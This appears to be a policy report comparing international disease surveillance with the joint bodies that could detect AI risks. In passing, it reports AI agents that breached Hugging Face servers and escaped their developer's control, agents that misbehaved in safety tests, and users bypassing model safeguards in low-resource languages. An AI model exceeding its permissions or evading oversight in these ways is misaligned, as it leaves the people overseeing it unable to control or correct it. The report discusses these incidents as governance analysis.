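The 2005 regulations gave this practice a legal basis. Article 9 lets the WHO consider reports from any source, but the WHO must raise them with the government concerned before acting. It must also share the reports with member countries, and may keep the source's identity confidential only where it can justify doing so. This might deter a doctor who fears her own health ministry from reporting. Under Article 10, the government must reply within 24 hours and send whatever information it has.

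The WHO has no right to send inspectors uninvited or to penalize a government that ignores the deadline, but it can tell other countries about the danger. Under the current regulations, the WHO "should" share what it knows if a government refuses its offer of help and the danger is large enough. The 2005 text used "may" instead of "should".

The power suits infectious disease because outbreaks leave public traces, such as a closed market or a run on a pharmacy. OpenAI's agents left traces on Hugging Face's servers and in OpenAI's logs, so a program that reads newspapers would have found nothing until the companies spoke publicly.

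### SARS: a true answer about a different illness

The Canadian network flagged an unusual respiratory illness in Guangdong province on November 27, 2002, eleven days after the first known case. The WHO asked China about it on December 5 and again on December 11. According to Heymann and Rodier's *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (2004), China replied the next day that its influenza laboratories had examined 23 virus samples and identified all but one as influenza B. It added that the number of cases was normal for the season.

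The WHO's influenza specialists received the reports, asked about influenza, and got an accurate, reassuring answer. But two outbreaks were probably under way in Guangdong at the time, ordinary influenza and the first wave of SARS. Any sector agency could miss a risk in the same way if it investigates a strange report with the tools of its own field.

The WHO heard nothing more for two months. On February 10, 2003, according to Hitt's *Early inklings about SARS*, news of the disease appeared on ProMED, an email list where doctors and scientists share reports of outbreaks. The next day China's health ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths, and Guangzhou's health bureau told the press that the illness had been spreading in the city for more than a month.

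On February 21 an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 12 guests and visitors. Some of them carried the virus to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, raised the alarm a week later and soon died of the disease. The WHO issued its global alert on March 12, 105 days after the first signal.

SARS went unrecognized in December, and in the weeks before February 11 local authorities knew of an outbreak but did not share the information with the WHO. But the warning worked very well. According to the WHO, nearly every place that imported the disease after the second alert, on March 15, either stopped it from spreading or had very few further cases, with the exception of Chinese provinces. The outbreak was over by July. SARS was also easier to contain than many viruses, since people seldom passed it on before they were visibly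 ill.

### Ebola: months of warnings and no alarm

Ebola was the harder test of the 2005 rules because the disease was already known. The outbreak began in Guinea in December 2013, and local clinics took about three months to identify the disease. From March 2014 the WHO knew that Ebola was circulating in Guinea and Liberia. Doctors Without Borders warned for months that the epidemic was getting out of control, according to PBS's *Ebola Outbreak Exposed “Organizational Failings” at WHO*. The WHO published regular bulletins but did not declare an emergency until August 8, when around 1,000 people had died. More than 11,000 people eventually died.

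The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), six experts led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. The failure was in issuing the warning. In its interim report, the panel could not explain why the alerts that reached the WHO between May and July had produced so little response, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response (Update)* (2015). The reasons given in the final report, as summarised by the Daily Maverick, included poor risk assessment, worry about economic damage to the affected countries, and fear of getting it wrong. Critics had accused the WHO of alarmism when it declared the 2009 influenza pandemic an emergency, an experience similar to the American tomato scare.

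The worry about economic damage had some basis. After the WHO declared the emergency, many governments restricted travel to West Africa although the WHO had not recommended it, and the panel found that this harmed the affected countries. Similarly, after South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, other governments stopped flights from the country within days. A country that expects such restrictions has a good reason to delay reporting, even when Annex 2 requires it to report.

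Stocking's panel also found that health agencies and humanitarian agencies had worked separately. Humanitarian workers knew how to move people and supplies quickly, but they did not fully understand the harm Ebola could do.

### COVID-19: five days to an alert, thirty to an emergency

The WHO's members commissioned an Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response to review the COVID-19 pandemic. Former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark chaired the panel. Its report *COVID-19* (2021) reconstructs the pandemic's first weeks from published studies, interviews and internal WHO documents.

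On December 30, 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. A Chinese business publication reported one of them the next morning, and by the end of that day the WHO had heard by three routes:

- Taiwan's disease control agency saw the media reports and emailed the WHO to ask for details.
- ProMED published a machine translation of the article, which the WHO's scanning system picked up.
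- The WHO's office in China read a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission about 27 cases.

This is the best recorded performance of the arrangements set up after SARS. It also supports having several sources, because the Canadian network that led detection in 2002 had stopped issuing alerts in May 2019. None of the three routes was a notification from the Chinese government under the International Health Regulations. The WHO invoked Article 10 on January 3, received information about 44 cases that day, and alerted every government on January 5.

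The next stage was much slower. A laboratory in Wuhan had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by January 2, but scientists elsewhere could not see a sequence until January 11. The first WHO mission reached Wuhan on January 20, the day Chinese experts confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO's expert committee met on January 22 and 23 and split on whether to recommend declaring an emergency. It met again a week later, and the director-general declared one on January 30.

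| | SARS | Ebola | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal to the WHO | November 27, 2002 | March 2014 | December 31, 2019 |
| Global alert | March 12, 2003 | August 8, 2014 | January 5, 2020 (notice to governments); January 30 (emergency) |
| Time between them | 105 days | More than 4 months | 5 days; 30 days |
| Step that failed | Recognition, then sharing | Warning | Recognition |

The Independent Panel thought that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by January 22, so the committee's split delayed the declaration by eight days. If cases double every five days, they triple in eight. The panel was more critical of how the WHO had described the risk until then. The WHO had said that the virus might spread between people but that definite evidence was lacking. The panel argued that, for a new respiratory pathogen, the WHO should have told governments to assume transmission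 until evidence showed otherwise. Wrongly assuming transmission for two weeks would have done much less harm than wrongly ruling it out.

The panel described "two worlds operating at very different speeds". News spread within hours through software and among scientists, while the regulations required the WHO to verify reports, respect confidentiality and weigh criteria. The panel called the regulations a conservative instrument that constrained fast action. That criticism is fair, but verification also protects countries from false rumours, and the WHO used its scanning network partly to refute them. The panel set out to avoid assigning blame, which may have made it gentler with China than the evidence warranted.

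Detection was complete by the end of January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China, yet most governments did little. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Many governments acted only after the WHO used the word "pandemic" on March 11, when there were 118,000 cases in 114 countries. That word had no legal meaning under the regulations at the time, and the WHO had already declared an emergency, the highest alert the regulations allowed.

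### Readiness scores that predicted nothing

Before 2020, countries scored their own preparedness for the WHO each year, averaging 64 out of 100, and 98 of them had invited outside experts to evaluate it. The Global Health Security Index, an academic ranking, put the United States first. The Independent Panel compared these scores with countries' reported COVID-19 death rates and found that the scores did not predict which countries would do well. The panel thought the measures had missed political leadership, trust in government and the ability to act quickly.

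Reported deaths are an imperfect measure, because a country with good hospitals and plenty of tests also counts more of its dead. Even so, the finding should worry anyone who relies on UNESCO's readiness assessments or the IMF's preparedness index for AI, which nobody has compared with what happened in an emergency. The panel recommended drills instead of questionnaires, so that officials could find and fix weaknesses before an outbreak.

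### Between the doctor and the vet

Most new human diseases come from animals, but the WHO gets its reports mainly from health ministries. A farmer with sick cattle calls a vet, who reports to an agriculture ministry. That ministry deals with the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a UN agency, and the World Organisation for Animal Health, a separate intergovernmental body. Sick wild animals often go unnoticed.

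In 2006, while H5N1 bird flu was spreading through poultry in Asia, Europe and Africa, the three organisations set up a shared early-warning system, known as GLEWS. Their staff compare the rumours and reports that each receives, and then the WHO checks them with health ministries, the animal-health organisation with chief veterinary officers, and the FAO with its field staff. For example, Rift Valley fever usually causes ewes to miscarry before herders fall ill. If one agency hears about the ewes and another about feverish herders in the same district, GLEWS gives them a chance to recognise that both reports come from one outbreak. GLEWS is one of the closest real arrangements to the pooling office in the earlier illustration, although it pools reports and judgement, not statistics.

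The system has no right of its own to demand information, so it can combine only what its members learn. Farmers have reason not to report disease, because a report can lead officials to slaughter a herd.

The UN Environment Programme joined the three organisations in a wider partnership in March 2022, bringing knowledge of forests, wildlife and land use, which influence where viruses jump between species. The four agencies have a joint plan of action for 2022 to 2026 and an advisory panel of experts, but the partnership created no new reporting duty for governments. Money has also been short. In 2020 the World Bank committed $220 million for such work in 13 countries, about 6% of the $3.4 billion that it thought poorer countries needed every year, according to The Independent Panel's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021).

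### Bird flu in American cows

H5N1 tested these arrangements again in 2024, this time in a country with excellent laboratories. Early that year, vets in the Texas Panhandle saw dairy cows eating less and giving thick, discoloured milk. Barn cats that drank the raw milk died. Nobody looked for bird flu at first because cattle were considered unlikely hosts, and the US Department of Agriculture did not confirm the virus until March 25. Genetic studies later suggested that it had jumped from wild birds to cattle around the end of 2023, so by then it had probably been spreading for two months or more.

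The international bodies then responded fairly quickly. On April 1 Texas announced that a dairy worker had caught the virus, and the United States told the WHO, as it must for any human infection with a new influenza subtype. The FAO, the WHO and the animal-health organisation published a joint assessment on April 23, 29 days after the first announcement. They judged the risk to the general public to be low.

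They had to rely on limited American data. When the Department of Agriculture posted genetic sequences of the virus in April, it left out each sample's date and state. Federal testing covered only milking cows that farmers wanted to move across state lines, and some farmers refused to let officials test their herds or workers. Food inspectors found traces of the virus in about one in five samples of shop milk. Pasteurisation had made the milk safe, but the result suggested an outbreak much larger than the few dozen infected herds officials knew about. Nationwide milk testing began only in December. By spring 2025 officials had found the virus in about 1,000 herds in 17 states and in 70 people.

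The gap between remits thus existed within a single government, where the agriculture department was responsible for cows, the food regulator for milk, and federal and state health departments for workers. The international system could connect only the results of tests already done, and it could not require more testing. The health regulations always require a report of even one infected worker, but whether an infected herd must be reported depends on how officials answer the four questions.

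### Amended rules and an unfinished treaty

WHO members amended the regulations in June 2024, and most of the amendments took effect for most countries on September 19, 2025. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the new text. Several changes answer problems that COVID-19 exposed:

- Annex 2 now names clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause among the events that officials must assess.
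- Governments "should" consult the WHO about events they cannot yet judge, where before they "may" have done so.
- The director-general can declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing emergency.
- The WHO must immediately tell other intergovernmental organisations about a notification that concerns their work, a duty that previously covered only the International Atomic Energy Agency.

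The last change is the most relevant to risks that span several agencies' remits, because it requires the WHO to share information with other agencies, which was previously optional. The duty applies only to the WHO, so the regulations do not require the FAO to tell the WHO about a sick herd.

The amendments did not address most of the Independent Panel's criticism. The panel had wanted the WHO to be able to publish outbreak information without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. The WHO must still consult the government before it releases information, and it still needs an invitation to send investigators. In *No time to gamble* (2024), the panel's chairs wrote that at the current rate of change COVID-19 would not be the last pandemic to cause such devastation. By April 2026 the panel viewed the amendments more favorably, and its *It's time to deliver a PABS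 Annex* (2026) called the improvements significant and said they had strengthened detection.

WHO members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, but no country can sign or ratify it yet because negotiators have not finished its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The annex would govern how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and what they receive in return. Benefit-sharing was already in dispute around the start of 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to the WHO's influenza network because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. If a country gains nothing from sharing samples early, it may not share them at all, and surveillance would then lose the samples that matter most.

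WHO (2026) announced on May 1 that negotiators needed more time, and all its members backed an extension, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. In September, members were still discussing what a government must do once it detects a pathogen, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. In November, they repeated their aim of finishing in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement also needs 60 ratifications, so it will probably not be in force before 2028.

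### Fewer people watching

The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, just before the deadline. Whether the unamended regulations still bind it depends on the dispute over its WHO membership. A country outside the WHO can be a party to the regulations, but it may withdraw from them on six months' notice.

US funding and staff mattered more to disease surveillance than US votes did. In January 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told its staff to stop working with the WHO. Atul Gawande, who had run global health at the US aid agency, said the freeze on foreign aid had halted bird flu monitoring in 49 countries. That March the WHO's director-general warned that a global network of more than 700 measles and rubella laboratories, funded entirely by the US, might have to close. The WHO later cut its own staff.

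The US plan to work with individual countries may preserve some of this monitoring. The United States would learn of an outbreak in Uganda, for example, from Ugandan officials, perhaps before the WHO did. But such a deal would not oblige either government to tell neighboring Kenya.

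## What do joint bodies on AI add?

Vets and doctors can compare rumours of disease through GLEWS. At least seven joint bodies on AI combine information from several agencies or countries, and all but one were created after ChatGPT's release. They would improve detection if they obtained signals that no sector agency has or connected signals that several agencies hold separately.

### Forty agencies in one group

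The heads of the WHO, the ILO, UNESCO and the IMF sit on the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination. The Board has an Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) lead together. More than forty UN bodies belong to the group. It would be the natural place for staff at the four agencies to compare odd findings about a chatbot.

Two committees of the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination asked for the 2024 white paper in October 2023, and the group finished it the following March. Five months is quick for forty organisations writing together, but far too slow for a warning. The paper is mainly an inventory of the rules and institutions that the UN could apply to AI. On cross-cutting subjects, the Board concluded that several bodies should divide the work of governance, and it offered cybersecurity as a model. ITU helps countries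 set up teams that respond to computer attacks, while the UN's drugs and crime office deals with cybercrime, its human rights office with rights and its disarmament office with the conduct of states. These bodies regularly share their experience, which helps to ensure that each aspect of cybersecurity reaches the right forum.

This division of labour suits a problem whose aspects everyone already knows. Mythos was a hacking tool that worried bank supervisors, but none of the bodies in the cybersecurity example deals with banks, so somebody would first have had to notice the connection to banking. Of the nine recommendations to the UN system in the paper's summary, the closest to a warning system would use existing UN networks to spread news of key technical developments. The group left the UN's role on existential risks from AI, and on complex AI-driven attacks on governments, for "further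 deliberations".

### Forty scientists

The panel that wrote the July 2026 report has a narrow job. The UN General Assembly resolution that created it, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it the task of synthesising and analysing existing research. It writes one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and may add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. The resolution gives the panel no right to ask a company or a government for unpublished material.

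It also keeps the panel out of military matters. The United Nations report applies this limit to chemical and biological weapons, so the panel could consider a private group's use of a model to make a pathogen, but not an army's. The distinction makes sense to diplomats, who discuss weapons elsewhere, but it is awkward for detecting risks, because a test showing that a model can explain how to grow a pathogen does not show whether a private group or an army will use it.

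The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on July 1, less than four months after its members first met. They had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report covers Mythos and cites material dated as late as June 1, so it was very current for a document by forty people.

The panel's most useful contribution is to connect findings from fields whose researchers seldom read each other's work. For instance, computational linguists studying Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, found that machine translation had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health official would see the danger at once but would not normally read the proceedings of a linguistics conference, while UNESCO's language specialists might see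 only a poor translation. The panel included the example in a report addressed to every government, as evidence that such systems are not ready for high-stakes use without proper adaptation and testing. This is progress on recognition, the second step of detection. However, the panel still depended on academics having published the result, and its report does not identify which clinics use the faulty tools.

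The panel says evidence is still thin on subjects including labour-market effects, the extent to which AI helps private groups misuse biology, and the effectiveness of governance instruments. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for good evidence may get it too late to act. The panel faces the same problem because it may only analyse existing research.

The timing of the Hugging Face breach illustrates the problem. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about the company's agents four days before the panel released its report, and OpenAI opened a security incident the day before the panel presented the report in Geneva on July 6. The report warned in general terms that tests of single agents cannot detect risks that emerge when several interact, but nobody on the panel could have known that OpenAI's agents were providing an example.

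The panel can publish thematic briefs at any time between its annual reports. It used its first, in September, to assess the breach. A second, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarised on November 20, deals mostly with how countries can benefit from AI, but includes a finding that users can bypass a model's protections more easily in some languages for which little data exists. Other briefs may cover child safety and financial markets. Briefs let the panel respond within weeks to a danger that is already public, but they do not help it discover hidden ones.

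### Who helps the panel, and who objects

The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, contributed money or in-kind support. Nine UN officials served as rapporteurs for the July report: three from UNESCO, two each from ITU and the human rights office, and one each from the industrial development organisation and the peacekeeping department. None came from the WHO, the ILO or the IMF, although the report has findings on health, jobs and the economy. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to draw on the inter-agency working group for support, so these three agencies could presumably lend staff later. For now, the people who know most about AI at the UN have only weak links to those who hold statistics on patients, workers and banks.

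The resolution passed without a vote in August 2025. The 117 to 2 vote in February 2026 was on appointing the panel's 40 members. The United States requested that vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian nominee's ties to his government. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

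US opposition to the panel has little effect on the quality of its science, because two Americans still sit on it, alongside two Chinese scientists, and all members have promised to take no instructions from governments. The opposition may matter more for access to information. The panel depends on what companies choose to disclose, and the US government is unlikely to encourage American companies to tell it more.

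Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that bodies like the UN's AI panel need both scientific freedom and governments that will listen, and that they decline when they lose that balance. The panel will face that test soon, as the General Assembly may decide whether to continue it during the session that opens in September 2027.

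### Two days in Geneva

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first, on July 6 and 7, 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from business, universities and civil society. No other forum on AI brings together as many governments, including those of countries where people use chatbots that nobody has tested in their languages.

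The meeting took no binding decisions, and the resolution did not provide for any. Its product is a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which came out on September 8, 63 days after the meeting closed. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
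- Gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Nothing in this list commits a government to tell another about an AI incident. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reviewed the national statements and found very little on which forum should keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. The recurring theme was access to the technology. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights, while the statements of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not.

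This emphasis is understandable in poorer countries, where a government whose hospitals have no AI tools has good reason to ask for some before it asks for warnings about AI risks. Even with a different emphasis, the Dialogue would be poorly suited to detecting risks, because it meets once a year and its first summary took another two months.

The second Dialogue, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate, because its co-chairs must hold consultations to reach "common understandings" on priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the Dialogue owes its legitimacy to including everyone, which also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum. Incident reporting could become one of the priorities, though it falls outside July's four areas.

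### A monitor that reads the news

The OECD has built the nearest thing in AI to the software that scanned the news for outbreaks before SARS. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system works in five steps:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes only events that the service has tagged with an AI concept.
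2. A small OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where an AI system has contributed to actual harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could.
3. The models classify each article about the event in the same way, and the most common answer wins. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and records details such as the type of harm, its severity and the people affected, using the three articles from the highest-ranked outlets.
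5. The system compares the summary with the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether to merge them.

The process runs every day on events between one and four days old. Of roughly 1,000 AI events a day, about 10 become entries according to one part of the page, and an average of 30 according to another. That is between 1% and 3%, a share much like that of the Canadian disease network. The WHO checked the network's findings with governments, but the OECD does not verify its entries, and nobody has a duty to answer questions about them.

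The OECD's *IMF Warns of AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risks to Global Financial System*, an April 2026 entry in the monitor, records Georgieva's remarks about Mythos. The software sensibly labelled the entry a hazard, since no attack had happened, and tagged it with finance, digital security and economic harm. An official at a health or labour agency who followed the monitor could have learned of the danger there without waiting for the IMF's own article. But the software also gave the AI system's task as "content generation", an odd description of a model that finds flaws in other programs, so anyone searching the monitor for hacking tools by task would have missed the entry. The head of a sector agency had already given the warning on television, so in this case the monitor helped with sharing but contributed nothing to the earlier steps.

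That limitation is built into the method, because the monitor can register a harm only after somebody else has recognised AI's part in it. In the painkiller example, newspapers in Lisbon might well report a cluster of poisonings, but the story would carry no AI tag and would not reach the classifier until a journalist connected the poisonings with a chatbot. This was less of a problem for the disease network, because a report of many people with pneumonia is clearly about disease even if nobody knows the cause.

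A monitor based on news reports also measures what editors find interesting. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD working paper, sorts the entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which is rising for some and falling for others. A theme's share can fall even when reports about it increase. If health reports rose from 20 out of 100 one year to 30 out of 300 the next, there would be 50% more of them, but their share would fall from 20% to 10%. An agency using the monitor as an early warning would need the counts as well, and even those could rise because a famous lawsuit had made reporters curious.

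The OECD has tried to collect better evidence than news reports. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries may adopt and adapt, and the OECD has been developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. Shared criteria would help considerably, because if a Danish hospital and a Brazilian regulator both recorded which model was involved, somebody could connect their cases. But the companies that know most have a strong legal reason not to report incidents. The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection of AI harms, explains that an incident report documents a harm, which a plaintiff needs in order to sue. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending.

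Developers report to the OECD about their general practices, under a voluntary framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. The OECD had submissions from 20 organisations when it published its first analysis. These describe how companies say they manage risk, which is useful background, but a company could file a thorough submission without disclosing a specific incident, such as its agents escaping that week.

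### The safety report and the institutes

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. Like the UN panel, it synthesises research and does not recommend policies. It concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, so it covers subjects such as biological misuse and loss of control in more depth than the panel does.

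The UN panel's report is only a limited check on the safety report. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel, both bodies read the same published studies, and the panel cites the safety report as its source for the evidence dilemma. A finance minister should therefore not count their agreement as two separate confirmations. The two reports differ mainly in audience, since the panel answers to all UN members and its report is presented to the Dialogue.

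National AI institutes are the only participants in any of these bodies that routinely test models themselves. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of them in November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. Members have run joint tests, including one in 2025 of AI agents working in several languages. Tests like this could catch faults, such as the Tigrinya ones the panel described, before patients encounter them. Some institutes also get access to models before release.

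The network has much less information than its members do. An institute that tests an unreleased model normally promises the developer confidentiality, so it may be unable to tell its partners about the most important result. Britain's institute decided on its own to report in August on agents that misbehaved in its tests. The United Nations panel lists the network among several venues that it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc", a fair description of a network that ten governments can join, ignore or leave at will. Most countries have no institute and depend on what the members publish.

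### A line between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Two months earlier, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had described the two countries as moving apart. The channel is the only arrangement for incidents described here that connects the governments of the two countries where companies develop almost all the leading models. In principle, it could carry a warning within hours.

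It is unclear how useful the channel will be. There seems to be no public definition of an incident or deadline for reporting one. A government can also share only what it knows, and in the summer OpenAI had no clear legal duty to tell Washington about its agents. If the channel had existed then, the US government would probably have had nothing to send until Hugging Face or OpenAI spoke publicly. Even when officials know of an incident, they may hesitate to report it, because telling a rival that a leading laboratory has lost control of an agent reveals a weakness as well as a danger. Existing lines have also gone unanswered at tense moments, as when China declined a call between the two countries' defence chiefs after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

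The channel could still be valuable in the worst cases, such as an AI agent attacking Chinese power stations from American servers, where each side would want to know quickly that the other had not ordered it. A health ministry in Mozambique would benefit only if one of the two governments chose to pass the information on.

### Where the signals run out

| Body | Signal | Recognition | Sharing | Warning | Can it require information? |
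|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN inter-agency working group | Whatever members bring | Possible, with no set procedure | Among UN bodies | Through the Board, if at all | No |
| UN scientific panel | Published research and companies' disclosures | Strong | Public reports and briefs | Yes, without prescribing action | No |
| Global Dialogue | Statements by governments and others | Weak | Once a year | Only through the co-chairs' summary | No |
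| OECD monitor | News, within about four days | By AI models, without verification | Public website | No, since entries are not official OECD views | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research | Strong | Public, yearly, with some updates | Yes, without recommending policy | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Members' own tests, some before release | Strong | As members choose | Individual institutes can | No, though some members can at home |
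| US–China channel | Incidents known to either government | By the two governments | Between the two | Not to others | Apparently not |

The first step, signal, remains largely uncovered. The panel and the safety report have made the world much less likely to misunderstand evidence that is already public, and both can issue warnings. The missing evidence is the kind only a developer has, such as the alert at OpenAI on June 27. The institutes come closest to it, but they obtain it by promising to keep it confidential.

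None of the seven bodies can require information from a company or a government. They are weaker in this respect than the sector agencies, which can at least put questions to their members. The WHO can demand an answer within 24 hours about a rumoured outbreak, whereas a government could ignore a question from the UN panel about a rumoured loss of control of an AI system.

The European Union, a member of the network of institutes, has the strongest legal power within these bodies through its AI Office. But the office could not simply forward information it obtained from a developer to Japan or Kenya, because the AI Act requires it to protect companies' confidential information.

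## Would a new AI agency detect more?

The obvious remedy for the joint bodies' weakness is a new agency with the right to demand information. In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments are not secretly building nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon supported the idea. By March 2024 the search for a single institution had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, 2024). *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that the search revived in September 2026, when twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for such a body.

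### One institution or many?

Nabil opposes a new agency and would build up AI expertise in the existing ones, mainly because governments don't agree on what a new agency would guard against. The United States, Russia and China broadly accept that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, but the long-term dangers of AI are still disputed. Governments disagree even on narrower subjects such as autonomous weapons. When the General Assembly passed its first resolution on them in October 2023, which was non-binding, India and Russia were among the five countries that voted against it, and China was among the eight that abstained. A new agency with a vague mandate would face similar disputes.

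Even if the WHO hired more doctors who understood chatbots, they would still be watching users and would not have learned of the alert at OpenAI on June 27. Nabil partly allows for this, since he accepts that some problems may need new institutions once the risks are clearer, and the Hugging Face breach has made at least one of those risks clearer.

Klein and Patrick expect a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no one in charge. Climate policy already works this way, through a UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds, the World Bank and networks of cities. They think this suits AI because different bodies can take on different tasks and choose their members to fit, and because governments can make progress without negotiating a treaty. They admit that it can leave gaps and duplicate work, and that a government that dislikes one forum can move to another. To limit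 these problems, they want countries to agree on shared principles early and to include rivals in the talks, as Britain did when it invited China to its 2023 summit.

Shared principles do little for detection because they do not get a company's test results to a health ministry. The regime complex that Klein and Patrick predicted has also largely come about. In *The AI governance regime complex*, Geith (2026) uses that term for today's young and partly overlapping institutions, so the three cases of 2026 show roughly how well a regime complex detects risks. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke calls the result a "confounding patchwork" and argues that the UN should at least coordinate it.

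*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade and environmental treaties to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of a central body. Without a central authority, one treaty can undermine another. For years the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, even though these are powerful greenhouse gases that climate negotiators were trying to reduce. Separate bodies also have to hire from the same small pool of AI experts, and poorer countries cannot afford to attend every meeting.

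But central bodies are slow to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while the round of talks that began in 1986, with 125 countries, took 91 months. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails it may block better attempts. Cihon and colleagues think such a body will probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth", or accept weaker powers in return for wide membership. They proposed monitoring whether existing institutions were coordinating and filling gaps by themselves, without taking a side on centralization. They also listed the most advanced AI among the subjects that international law did not clearly cover. Six years later, international law still doesn't clearly cover it, which counts against waiting much longer.

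Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divide the work by function. The group, which included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four possible bodies:

- A commission to build scientific agreement on risks and benefits.
- An organisation to set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A partnership to give poorer countries access to advanced AI.
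- A joint project for safety research.

The UN's scientific panel now does much of the commission's job, and its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, helped write the proposal. Only the standards organisation would provide new information for detecting risks, and only if governments let it monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that standards take a long time to write and that a frontier model is outdated within a year. They would limit the organisation to advanced systems that pose global risks and have it work with faster expert groups.

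Drawing that limit is difficult. Most proposals cover any model whose training used more than a certain amount of computing. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues propose that a network of national AI institutes do the checking, under a treaty that would let the network pause a model's development.

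Accascina's proposal in PassBlue is the most modest. The UN would form a small standing unit to test models, using existing assets such as its International Computing Centre. It would invite developers to extend their voluntary agreements with the British and American institutes to this unit. Accascina concedes that neither the United States nor China seems keen to open its laboratories, but argues that nuclear inspection looked just as hopeless in 1953, four years before the IAEA was founded.

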